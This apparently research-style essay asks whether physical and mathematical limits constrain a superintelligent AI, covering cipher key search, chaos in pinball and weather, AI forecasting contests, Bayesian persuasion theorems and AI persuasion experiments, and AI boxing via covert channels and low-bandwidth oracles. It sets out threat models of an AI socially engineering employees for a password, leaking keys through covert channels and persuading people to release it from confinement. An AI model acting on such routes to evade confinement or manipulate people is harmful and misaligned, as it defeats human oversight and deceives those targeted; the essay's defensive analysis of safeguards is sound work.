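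All this limits only the method of trying every key. A huge number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a problem hard, and the 85,900-point problem has vastly more tours than AES-256 has keys. Concorde could discard tours in large groups because it could calculate a minimum length for the tours in each group. The keys of a good cipher can't be searched this way, because a key with one wrong bit produces gibberish that looks no closer to the original file than the output of any other wrong key.

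Nobody has proved that AES-256 has no shortcut. A proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't settle this, because it would concern worst cases, while a cipher has to be hard to break for almost every key. Confidence in AES-256 comes from more than two decades of failed attempts to break it, and an AI system better at mathematics than people might find a weakness they missed.

An attacker may not need to break the cipher. Suppose a badly designed program derives its keys from passwords, and only a trillion of them are likely. A computer that tests a million passwords per second can try them all in under 12 days. The attacker can also copy a key from a computer's memory while the key is in use, or talk an employee into handing it over.

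Engineers can still build the kind of barrier Pebblebed has in mind. If a file is encrypted with a random key and the only copy of the key is on paper in a safe, an AI system that steals the file can't read it by trying keys, however intelligent the system is. The barrier protects only that file, and only until somebody types the key into a computer the system can reach.

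## Chaos as a limit on prediction

In a *chaotic* system, small errors in the inputs to a prediction grow exponentially, so predictions eventually fail even on a computer with unlimited time and memory. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, uses the example of pinball to argue that this limits the skill of any intelligence.

### Twelve bounces

Heninger (2023) reduces the game to a ball that moves without friction among three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between any two disks is 5 centimetres. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

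Imagine two launches in the same direction, the second a tiny distance d to one side of the first. The balls hit the first disk at slightly different points. Because the disk is curved, its surface at those two points faces in directions that differ by an angle of at least d/R. Reflection doubles this, so the balls leave in directions that differ by at least 2d/R. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R apart. Therefore

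new error ≥ (2L/R) × old error = 5 × old error

After N bounces the error has grown by a factor of at least 5ᴺ. If it starts at 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, then after 12 bounces it is

5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres ≈ 2.4 × 10⁸ × 10⁻¹⁰ metres = 2.4 centimetres

This is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the next disk in the middle while the other misses it.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. If errors grow in proportion to e^(λt), where t is time and λ is a constant called the Lyapunov exponent, then

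prediction time = (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error / initial error)

In pinball, λ is ln 5, or about 1.6, per bounce. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely adds ln 1000 / ln 5, or about 4.3, bounces to the prediction. A player who can place the ball to within a hundredth of a millimetre and tolerate an error of 2 centimetres can predict fewer than five bounces. Placing it to within the width of an atom, which is 100,000 times more precise, raises this to just under 12. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes such gains as logarithmic returns.

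Heninger claims that nobody can place the ball more precisely than this, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle would then make its velocity less certain, but this limit is too strict for such a heavy object. The principle requires the uncertainties in position and velocity to multiply to at least ħ/2m, where m is the mass. For an 80-gram ball, this is about 7 × 10⁻³⁴ square metres per second. At a speed of one metre per second, the ball could then reach the first disk with an error of only about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. The random vibration of atoms in the disks would probably spoil the prediction sooner. But even an error of 10⁻¹⁷ metres would extend the prediction by only ten bounces, to about 22, so Heninger's main point still holds.

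The weather is the best-known chaotic system. Heninger and Johnson say that after about 10 days, simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess from historical climate records. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* says forecasts become random after about 15 days. Better instruments may help even less with weather than with pinball. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large weather systems. If so, each extra level of detail in the measurements extends the forecast by less than the one before.

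### What this implies about a superintelligence

Heninger and Johnson consider a superintelligence whose cognitive ability and computing power are limited only by the laws of physics. Any limit on such a machine also applies to weaker ones. They conclude that some of its abilities have low ceilings, and that in chaotic systems extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.

They have no doubt that a machine could still greatly outdo people at many tasks. They also point out that the statistics of a chaotic system can be predictable even when its exact path is not. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day three months from now, but climate records show how often it rains there at that time of year. In some chaotic systems, though, the statistics also change unpredictably.

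Individual neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, but it is unclear whether the brain as a whole does. Heninger and Johnson suggest that if it does, people might be harder to manipulate, and a computer emulation of a brain might be much harder to build, or even impossible. They treat the difficulty of emulation as an upper bound on the difficulty of building AGI, so they would take this as a reason to expect AGI to be harder to build too.

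The inference about emulation is weak. If chaos in the brain amplifies atomic noise, even a perfect physical copy of a person would soon think different thoughts from the original. An emulation would diverge too, but it could still be just as capable. If the brain uses chaos as a source of variety, a random number generator could probably supply that variety instead. Developers built today's language models by training them, without copying a brain.

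### Predicting a system and controlling it

Heninger argues that a player who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. But he also describes how professional pinball players avoid the part of the board where the ball's path is chaotic. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a high-scoring ramp, and let the ramp return it to the flippers. So the 12-bounce limit on prediction is real, but it doesn't limit their scores.

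Heninger regards this as avoiding chaos, but his critics regard it as skilled control. A controller can also deal with chaos directly through feedback, by measuring what has happened and correcting it. Suppose a camera locates the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre, and a magnet nudges it back on course before each bounce. The error grows to about half a millimetre by the next disk, and the magnet reduces it to a tenth again. This can go on for as long as the machine works. Predicting 100 bounces in advance would instead require knowing the starting position to within about 10⁻⁷² metres, which is unachievable.

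The controller needs to predict only one bounce ahead, however long the game lasts, as long as it makes each correction before the error becomes too large for the available force to correct. Some systems can be controlled without measurements. For example, a rigid pendulum will balance upside down if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough.

Sensitivity to small changes can also help a controller, since a small push may have a large effect later. In the early 1980s NASA sent ISEE-3, a spacecraft with little fuel left, past the Moon several times to put it on course to meet a comet in 1985. Engineers could do this because they kept tracking the spacecraft and adjusting its path.

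If a controller can no longer observe the system or act on it, the formula for prediction time applies again. Control also becomes harder when someone else is working against the controller. These are limits on access and speed, and greater intelligence may help overcome them.

Finally, a planner can choose a plan that doesn't depend on the unpredictable part. Someone who needs a storm can wait for one, and a farmer can insure a crop against hail without knowing when it will fall.

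Without further premises, the argument from chaos would also prove that people can't plan, since they live in the same chaotic world. To show that an AI system couldn't do much better than people, proponents of the argument would have to show that people already exploit nearly all the predictable structure in the world, which chaos theory doesn't establish.

### Other reasons why predictions fail

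Some systems are hard to predict even from perfect measurements. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if finding its state after a million steps requires working through essentially all of them. His examples include a simple rule for colouring rows of cells black or white, in which each cell's colour depends on three cells in the row above. The starting row is known exactly, so there is no measurement error to grow, but Wolfram conjectures that there is still no shortcut to later rows.

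A faster computer helps with irreducibility, because it can run through the steps before the real process does. It doesn't help much with chaos, where the missing piece is information about the starting state. In Heninger's pinball, for example, each bounce takes only simple geometry to calculate, but the player doesn't know exactly how the ball starts. Irreducibility also differs from NP-hardness, which concerns how the work grows with problem size on the worst instances of a problem.

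Predictions about people's lives fail for reasons that are less clear. The Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, used a long-running study of American children born around 2000. The organisers gave researchers nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, collected from the child's birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. The researchers saw the outcomes for half the families and had to predict them for the rest.

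The organisers scored the 160 teams on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Complex machine-learning methods did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

This striking failure doesn't establish a hard bound. No derivation shows that 0.2 is the maximum, and the result applies only to one set of survey data and the methods of the time. The surveys may have missed things that mattered, such as a helpful teacher, and a few thousand families may be too few to learn from. Some outcomes may depend on chance events after age nine. The experiment doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

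### AI forecasters in 2026

Forecasting contests give some evidence about how close people are to the ceiling. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a seasonal Cup in which people and AI systems estimate the probabilities of events over about four months. In September 2026 an AI won for the first time. Bots also took second and fifth place against hundreds of entrants, Hindustan Times reports. The winner, laertes, took less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars to build, according to its developer. The British startup Mantic's bot came second, according to CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026).

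In July, Metaculus forecasters had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. But a Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a great deal. A leaderboard in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows Mantic's bot in fifth place on 20 August, about two weeks before it finished second. The human entrants also may not be the best forecasters in the world.

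Metaculus makes a stricter comparison in a separate series called FutureEval, for which it recruits ten professional forecasters. In the spring round, it scored 173 bots on 297 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the summer round the professionals were ahead of a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Professionals still took the top four individual places.

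The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* uses another test to compare AI models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all date from 2024, so the models are being compared with a fixed set of past forecasts. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts.

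Planning requires a different kind of forecast, a conditional one that predicts what would happen if somebody took a particular action. Experts quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought in November 2026 that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these forecasts, though improving.

The bots may still be improving, so their parity with people doesn't show that both have reached the ceiling. There is also older evidence that skilled forecasters can predict human affairs much further ahead than others can. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. In pinball, predicting five times as far ahead would mean raising the ratio of tolerated error to initial error to the fifth power, for example from a thousand to 10¹⁵. No superforecaster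 has information that much better than other people's. The questions in these contests must therefore contain structure that most people miss, and an AI system may find more of it.

### Which plans chaos rules out

Chaos rules out plans that depend on a chaotic system producing one particular outcome long after the last chance to correct course. For example, an AI system can't disturb the air today so that hail falls on a chosen town in two months, because it can't work out which disturbance to make. But chaos doesn't rule out a cyberattack that works in any weather, or a campaign to influence an election that can change its message every day.

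Human defenders face the same limits, and probably lose at least as much from them. They have to prepare for many possible attacks, while an attacker needs only one plan that works without long-range prediction. The attacker can also choose its timing at random. Feedback helps whichever side observes more and reacts sooner, and software can react in milliseconds where a government may take months. But a system that has to hide is at a disadvantage, because every measurement or correction could expose it, while defenders can monitor openly. Defenders can also choose safeguards that don't depend on a forecast, such as a spare power line, which helps no matter why the first one failed.

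## Limits on persuasion

An AI system that controls no machinery can still cause harm if it can talk people into acting for it. A hard bound on persuasion would therefore rule out many kinds of harm. Economists have published two relevant theorems. One caps how often a speaker can persuade a rational listener, and the other concerns how much work it takes to find a persuasive message.

### The prosecutor and the judge

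Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both start with the same belief, called the *prior*, that a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge convicts if the evidence raises her belief to at least 0.5. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but the judge knows what he chose, and he must report the full results honestly.

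With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it then points to all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that half of these 60 people are innocent, but a 0.5 probability of guilt is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts all 60.

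No investigation can do better than this. Before the judge sees the evidence, the average of the beliefs she might end up with, weighted by their probabilities, must equal her prior. Otherwise she could predict which way the evidence would move her, and she should already have moved. Suppose she convicts with probability q. Her belief is at least 0.5 whenever she convicts and at least zero otherwise, so

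0.3 ≥ 0.5 × q, and therefore q ≤ 0.6

In general, the speaker's chance of success is at most the prior divided by the threshold. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that rationality imposes no other restriction, because every spread of beliefs that averages out to the prior can result from some investigation.

The speaker's intelligence doesn't appear in the formula, so a superintelligent prosecutor could not exceed 60% either. The bound can also be very low. Suppose a bank clerk thinks that one in a thousand urgent phone requests to move money is genuine, and acts only when she is at least 90% sure that a request is genuine. If she meets the theorem's premises, callers can persuade her at most once in 900 requests.

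### When the listener doesn't know how the evidence was chosen

Most formal work on persuasion assumes a listener like this judge. Little's (2023) review of such models covers only listeners who understand the speaker's strategy and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Real listeners often don't know the strategy, and the ceiling on persuasion rises quickly when they don't.

Suppose the prosecutor secretly runs his test up to five times on each defendant and reports only a result that points to guilt. All five tests clear an innocent defendant with probability (4/7)⁵, or about 6%. The judge thinks there was only one test, so she still convicts when the reported result points to guilt, and she now convicts about 96% of defendants. If she knew about the five tests, such a result would be almost no evidence of guilt to her, and she would acquit.

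The theorem also assumes that the speaker and listener share a prior. Alonso and Câmara study what happens when their priors differ in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*. If 60% of defendants are guilty but the judge believes 30% are, the original investigation leads her to convict 77% of all defendants. The theorem caps how often the judge should expect to be convinced, and that expectation matches the actual rate only if her prior is accurate.

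The listener also needs a prior for everything the speaker might bring up. A commenter on *Bayesian persuasion*, a LessWrong forum post that applies the model to AI, expects that listing the possible states of the world is usually impossible. The theorem also covers only influence through information. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the speaker can't pay the listener or change what she stands to gain, and Kamenica (2019) treats payments and threats of violence as a separate way of influencing people. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an AI system that blackmails an engineer.

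The ceiling is a real hard bound, but it depends heavily on the premise that the listener understands how the speaker chose its evidence. When the speaker is far more intelligent, that may be as hard as not being misled. The clerk can get some of the same protection without understanding the caller if the bank requires her to hang up and call the customer's number on file.

### Choosing which facts to tell

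Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, treats the search for something persuasive to say as a computational problem. A speaker has a set of facts and may disclose any selection of them. The listener starts with a probability for each possible state of the world, and each disclosed fact rules out the states that contradict it. Let E be the claim the speaker wants the listener to believe, R the selection of facts, and p the required level of belief. The problem is to decide whether there is any R such that

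P(E | R) ≥ p

Choosing which facts to disclose is difficult because facts change each other's meaning. A buyer may be glad to hear that a used car has had only one owner, but less glad to learn that the owner was a taxi firm. Learning that the engine is new might then remove that concern. The seller therefore can't score each fact separately and disclose the ones with the best scores.

Wojtowicz proves that the persuasion problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed selection is quick, since it only requires removing the excluded states and calculating the probability of E among the rest, but finding a selection is hard in the worst case. The proof uses exact cover, a puzzle known to be hard, in which the task is to choose sets from a given collection so that together they contain every element exactly once. Wojtowicz translates this puzzle into a persuasion problem, so any fast method for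 persuasion would also solve the puzzle quickly.

The published translation contains a mistake. It ensures that no element belongs to *all* of the chosen sets, but an exact cover requires that no two of them share an element. For example, with the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, disclosing all three corresponding facts convinces the listener, although no choice of these sets covers 1, 2 and 3 exactly once. The translated problem is always easy, because no fact in it counts against the claim and the speaker can disclose everything.

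The theorem is still true, because a related puzzle called set cover gives a valid proof. Here there are n sets, and the question is whether some k of them (with k less than n) together contain every element. The translation works as follows:

- Each element becomes a state of the world in which the claim is false, with weight n.
- Each set becomes a fact that rules out the states for its elements. The fact also rules out one state in which the claim is true, with weight 1 and a different one for each fact.
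- One further state, in which the claim is false, has weight 1, and no fact rules it out.

Each disclosure now removes some of the support for the claim. If the speaker discloses k facts that together rule out all the element states, the odds for the claim are n − k to 1. Disclosing more facts, or failing to rule out an element state, lowers the odds. If the threshold is set at n − k to 1, the speaker can succeed only if k or fewer sets together contain every element.

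### Hard to find, easy to accept

With 40 facts there are 2⁴⁰ possible selections, or about 10¹². A computer that tests a million per second can try them all in under two weeks, which no person could do. With 300 facts there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ selections, and even Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would need around 4 × 10³⁹ seconds to try them all at one selection per operation.

This helps to explain why persuasion takes people so much effort. Lawyers, lobbyists and advertisers spend much of their time looking for a combination of facts that will persuade. Wojtowicz also uses the theorem to explain why people can be persuaded with information that is already public. Someone who could have put an argument together from the newspapers may never have found it, but can easily follow it once somebody else has. Wojtowicz treats choosing a story that makes known facts look favourable as an equivalent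 problem.

The theorem does not limit how persuasive a machine can be. It concerns the worst case, and Wojtowicz points out that cherry-picking is often easy. If each fact is a separate measurement and the claim is that the average is high, the speaker can report only the highest ones. A speaker also needs only one selection that works, which may turn up long before the search is complete. Most importantly, the theorem is about how hard it is to find a message, not how the message affects a listener. A machine that can compare a trillion selections has an advantage over a person who can compare twenty, and the extra searching does not make the result harder for a listener to accept.

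Wojtowicz's listener is also much easier to mislead than the judge, because the listener takes each disclosed fact at face value, without considering that somebody chose to disclose it.

### Bigger models and single messages

Experiments can measure how persuasive present systems are, but they can't prove a ceiling. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 language models write 720 short messages on ten American policy issues. They showed these messages to some of 25,982 adults and compared the readers' opinions with those of adults who had read nothing. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points towards the position it argued for. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human researchers who wrote messages for comparison.

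Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains shrank as size increased. On the fitted curve, a model ten times larger gains about 2.9 points. The study later appeared in PNAS as *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025). According to Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, the best-fitting curve in the published version implies that making today's largest models ten times larger would add less than one point.

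A logarithmic curve flattens but never stops rising, so the curve alone doesn't imply a ceiling. The argument for a ceiling depends on why larger models were more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues scored the messages for whether they were coherent, on topic and on the right side of the issue. After they adjusted for these scores, model size made no significant difference to persuasiveness. The largest models already had perfect scores, so a further increase in size could not make them more persuasive in this way. The researchers put the ceiling at roughly 12 points, but warned that it could be higher for models trained to persuade, which theirs were not.

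### Conversations

The estimate of 12 points applied to messages that people read once. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested conversations, in which people could argue back. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults chatted with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and the difference was 52% for GPT-4.5. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

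In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. The British experiments were very large, and their result looks more reliable for ordinary chat. Both groups found that tailoring messages to the individual adds little, less than half a point in the British experiments.

Model size again mattered less than post-training and the choice of replies, so a limit on size would not work as a limit on persuasion. A tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o with the same size but different post-training were 3.5 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. Using only the replies it picked raised a small open model from about 6 points to about 9,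 level with an earlier GPT-4o.

The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, was 27% more persuasive than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. But when the later version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, the accuracy of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the best model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed.

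These shifts suggest that the participants were not like the judge. The issues were politically balanced, and the models argued for whichever side the researchers assigned. A rational listener who had accurate priors and took this into account would move towards the assigned side on some issues and away from it on others, and over many issues the average movement would be zero. The participants moved towards it by around nine points. This is only a loose test, because agreeing with a policy isn't the same as believing a factual claim.

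### Against debaters and fundraisers

None of this shows whether AI is more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first appeared June 2026) reports four experiments on this, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, a website matched each participant with a person or an AI system for a text conversation about a British policy. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and didn't learn which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

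The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to elite debaters. Before the first experiment, 1,154 people competed in a persuasion tournament, and 87 of the best then faced the AI. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. The fundraisers in the third experiment had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

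| Human persuaders | Number | Shift over control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters only with the AI systems in the second experiment, while the other rows use an average over three experiments. Before the second experiment, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by one point, which could be due to chance. No individual debater, fundraiser or survey worker was reliably better than the AI.

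In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. They talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, people gave 21.3 pence more after talking to Claude and 6.6 pence more after talking to a fundraiser. Claude's effect was more than three times as large, but the ratio between total donations was smaller because the control group also gave money.

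The effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither Claude nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

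### Slowing the AI down

In one condition of the second experiment, the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. The AI systems normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, whereas the debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds.

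The likely reason is that the AI could no longer make as many claims. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had made things up.

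This suggests that a practical safeguard is to limit how much and how fast a system can write to the people it deals with. The limit in the experiment cut the AI's output over a typical conversation from about 1,900 words to about 350. An operator could enforce such a cap in ordinary software, without understanding the model or judging whether its arguments were honest.

Even when slowed, the AI was as persuasive as champion debaters who had trained for the task, and it moved people's views by nearly ten points. The speed cap removed its advantage over experts, but it remained far more persuasive than ordinary people. The cap also applied only to individual conversations, so an AI system that holds a million slow conversations at once still writes far more than any group of debaters.

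The result is a measurement of particular models from 2025 and 2026, not a theorem. The models were told to persuade by supplying information, a strategy that favours long messages, and nobody had trained them to make the most of 50 words. The experiment also changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered. A cap on words limits how much information reaches the listener, but a few words can be enough if they are the right ones, such as a password or a threat. A hard bound on persuasion would also require a maximum effect per word, which nobody has derived.

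### Does persuasion need to be superhuman?

People in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid to stay for the conversation. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks AI probably doesn't yet outdo professionals outside the lab, where persuasion includes building relationships and holding attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that success in studies hasn't carried over to real life because AI systems "can't make you listen". Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this and add that their persuaders were strangers to the participants, who may respond differently to someone they know and trust.

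Attention is only a soft limit on persuasion, because hundreds of millions of people already choose to talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and companies can put the same systems into search engines, games and customer service.

Another argument, based on evolution, is that machines have little room to improve on people at persuasion. Humans have depended on persuading one another, and on resisting persuasion, for as long as they have had language, whereas hardly anyone's survival has depended on higher mathematics. This is a reasonable guess about how much room is left, but it doesn't establish a limit. Even if the best AI persuader were never much better than a good human one, it could still be dangerous because it could approach so many people.

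Suppose an AI system wants a password that any of a company's 1,000 employees could give it, and each has a 0.5% chance of being talked into it. A con artist who approaches one employee will almost certainly fail. If the employees decide independently, a system that approaches all of them succeeds with probability

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

Doubling the AI's persuasive skill, so that each employee has a 1% chance of giving in, raises the chance that at least one gives in to only 99.996%. Nearly all the danger comes from the number of attempts, so capping persuasive skill at the human level would do little to reduce it.

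The employees can warn each other. If each conversation has a 5% chance of ending in a report to the security team, and the first report stops the campaign, an attacker who approaches people one at a time succeeds only about 9% of the time. A machine can avoid this by contacting everyone in the same minute, before any warning spreads. A better defence is to require more than one employee's consent. If two particular managers must both approve, and persuading one doesn't make the other easier to persuade, the attacker's chance of success falls to one in 40,000.

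## Information limits on boxing

*Boxing*, also called confinement, means running an AI system with only a few restricted channels to the outside world. A program can affect the world only by sending something out, such as text on a screen, a command to another machine or a change in how much power it draws. Information theory limits how much can pass through a channel, no matter how intelligent the sender is.

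### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered an early form of this problem, in which a customer runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it won't pass the data to the program's owner. A leak is harder to detect than a wrong answer because it usually leaves no trace. Lampson wanted rules that would stop any program from leaking, including one written to leak. Applying such rules doesn't require inspecting the program, so the undecidability of containment is no obstacle to them.

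Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. A program may write to storage that an outsider can read. It may hide data in its legitimate output, such as the bill it sends for its services. Or it may use a *covert channel*, which nobody intended to carry information. For example, a program can work harder at some moments than at others, and another program can detect the slight slowdowns this causes in the rest of the computer. Lampson noted that even a tiny, noisy effect can carry a message reliably, though perhaps very slowly, if the sender uses a suitable code.

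The US government later adopted a broader definition. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) defines a channel as covert if a program can use it to transfer information in violation of the system's security policy. The same channel can therefore be covert under one policy and permitted under another. A boxed AI is permitted to answer questions, so a misleading answer is not a leak, and closing every covert channel does not prevent misleading answers.

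Complete isolation would solve Lampson's problem, but he thought it impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can carry information. The alternative is to find and block every channel, but Lampson doubted that there was a rigorous way to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, argue that many practical systems can never be entirely free of such channels, because features that make a system reliable also create them. For example, a database has to confirm that it has received an update, and the timing of the confirmation can carry information.

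Lampson also mentioned a cheaper alternative for customers who can accept some leakage, which is to limit the capacity of the covert channels.

### What capacity limits

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, worked out how fast information can travel through a noisy channel. Let X be what the sender puts in and Y what the receiver gets. Each use of the channel conveys as many bits as it removes from the receiver's uncertainty about X:

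I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The *capacity* is the largest value this can take over all the ways the sender could choose the inputs. Shannon proved that at any rate below capacity, a good enough code makes errors as rare as the sender likes, but no code can do this at rates above capacity.

Suppose a channel carries one bit per use and flips 11% of the bits at random. After seeing the output, the receiver still has about half a bit of uncertainty about each input, so the capacity is about half a bit per use. To deliver 1,000 bits reliably, even a superintelligent sender needs about 2,000 uses.

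Capacity is a long-run average, so it can be a misleading measure of safety. Moskowitz and Kang describe a noiseless channel on which the first bit takes one clock tick, the second takes two, the third takes four, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate, n/(2ⁿ − 1), falls towards zero as n grows, and the channel's capacity is zero. Yet it delivers a four-bit message without error in 15 ticks. Another of their examples also has zero capacity, but it delivers 100 bits in the first tick and only noise afterwards. They propose an additional test, the "small message criterion", which accounts for a message's length and how accurately it arrives.

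A slow leak matters more when the secret is small. US defence criteria from the 1980s treated covert channels slower than one bit per second as acceptable in most applications. At one bit per second, a terabyte of data would take about 250,000 years to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take just over four minutes.

If a total of at most k bits can leave a box while it is in use, people outside can receive at most 2ᵏ different messages. This is a hard bound, but it limits only the number of possible messages, not their consequences. A yes-or-no answer is one bit whether it concerns tomorrow's weather or the safety of restarting a damaged reactor.

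### An oracle with 1,024 answers

An *oracle* is an AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analyses ways of controlling an oracle and finds that even this design is hard to make safe. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, suggests allowing only the answers "yes", "no" and "undetermined", so that the oracle would need much longer to persuade people to release it. That suggestion is consistent with the persuasion experiment in which limiting the length and speed of an AI's responses removed its lead over expert debaters.

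Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, develop the idea into a "low-bandwidth oracle". They assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and knows of a message that would get people to release it. Its designers write a list of permitted answers after checking that none could lead to its release. The oracle can only choose from this list, so it can't send the message that would free it.

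If an answer is 10 bits long, the list has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries, few enough for people to check them all. The table is based on a reviewer spending five minutes on each answer and working 2,000 hours a year.

| Length of answer | Possible answers | Time to check them all | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 | 10 minutes | Yes or no |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 85 hours | One item from a list of 1,024 |
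| 20 bits | about 1 million | 44 years | A probability to six decimal places |
| 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion | 46 million years | A 12-digit number |

Ordinary text allows far too many possible answers for such a review. Each language model token carries up to 17 bits, so three tokens can allow a thousand times more answers than the last row.

The guarantee is worth having when the review is feasible, because reviewers need to understand only the answers and the people who will read them, not the AI. The list stays just as safe if the developer retrains the oracle or makes it a thousand times more capable.

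But the reviewers can't judge an answer without knowing the question. The number 17 is harmless as the answer to a sum, but could be lethal as the answer to which of 1,024 chemicals to add to a water supply. The reviewers have to consider what people would do if they received each answer, including the false ones. If a false answer would cause a disaster and people have no other way to check it, it can't be on the list, and the oracle is useless for that question.

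Some answers also change the facts they describe. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of an oracle that predicts which company's shares will do best over the next week. If investors believe the oracle and buy those shares, the prediction may come true for that reason alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider an oracle most dangerous to consult when it can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it, and a ten-bit answer is enough to do this.

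For longer answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating K, the length of the shortest message that could lead to the oracle's release, and permitting every message shorter than K. But nobody has a way to derive K. To know that K is more than 40 bits, we would already have to know that none of the trillion possible 40-bit messages is dangerous, so a limit based on K assumes the safety it was supposed to establish.

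### What ten bits are worth

An answer of k bits can remove at most k bits of the reader's uncertainty on average, so shortening an oracle's answers to make it safer also makes it less informative.

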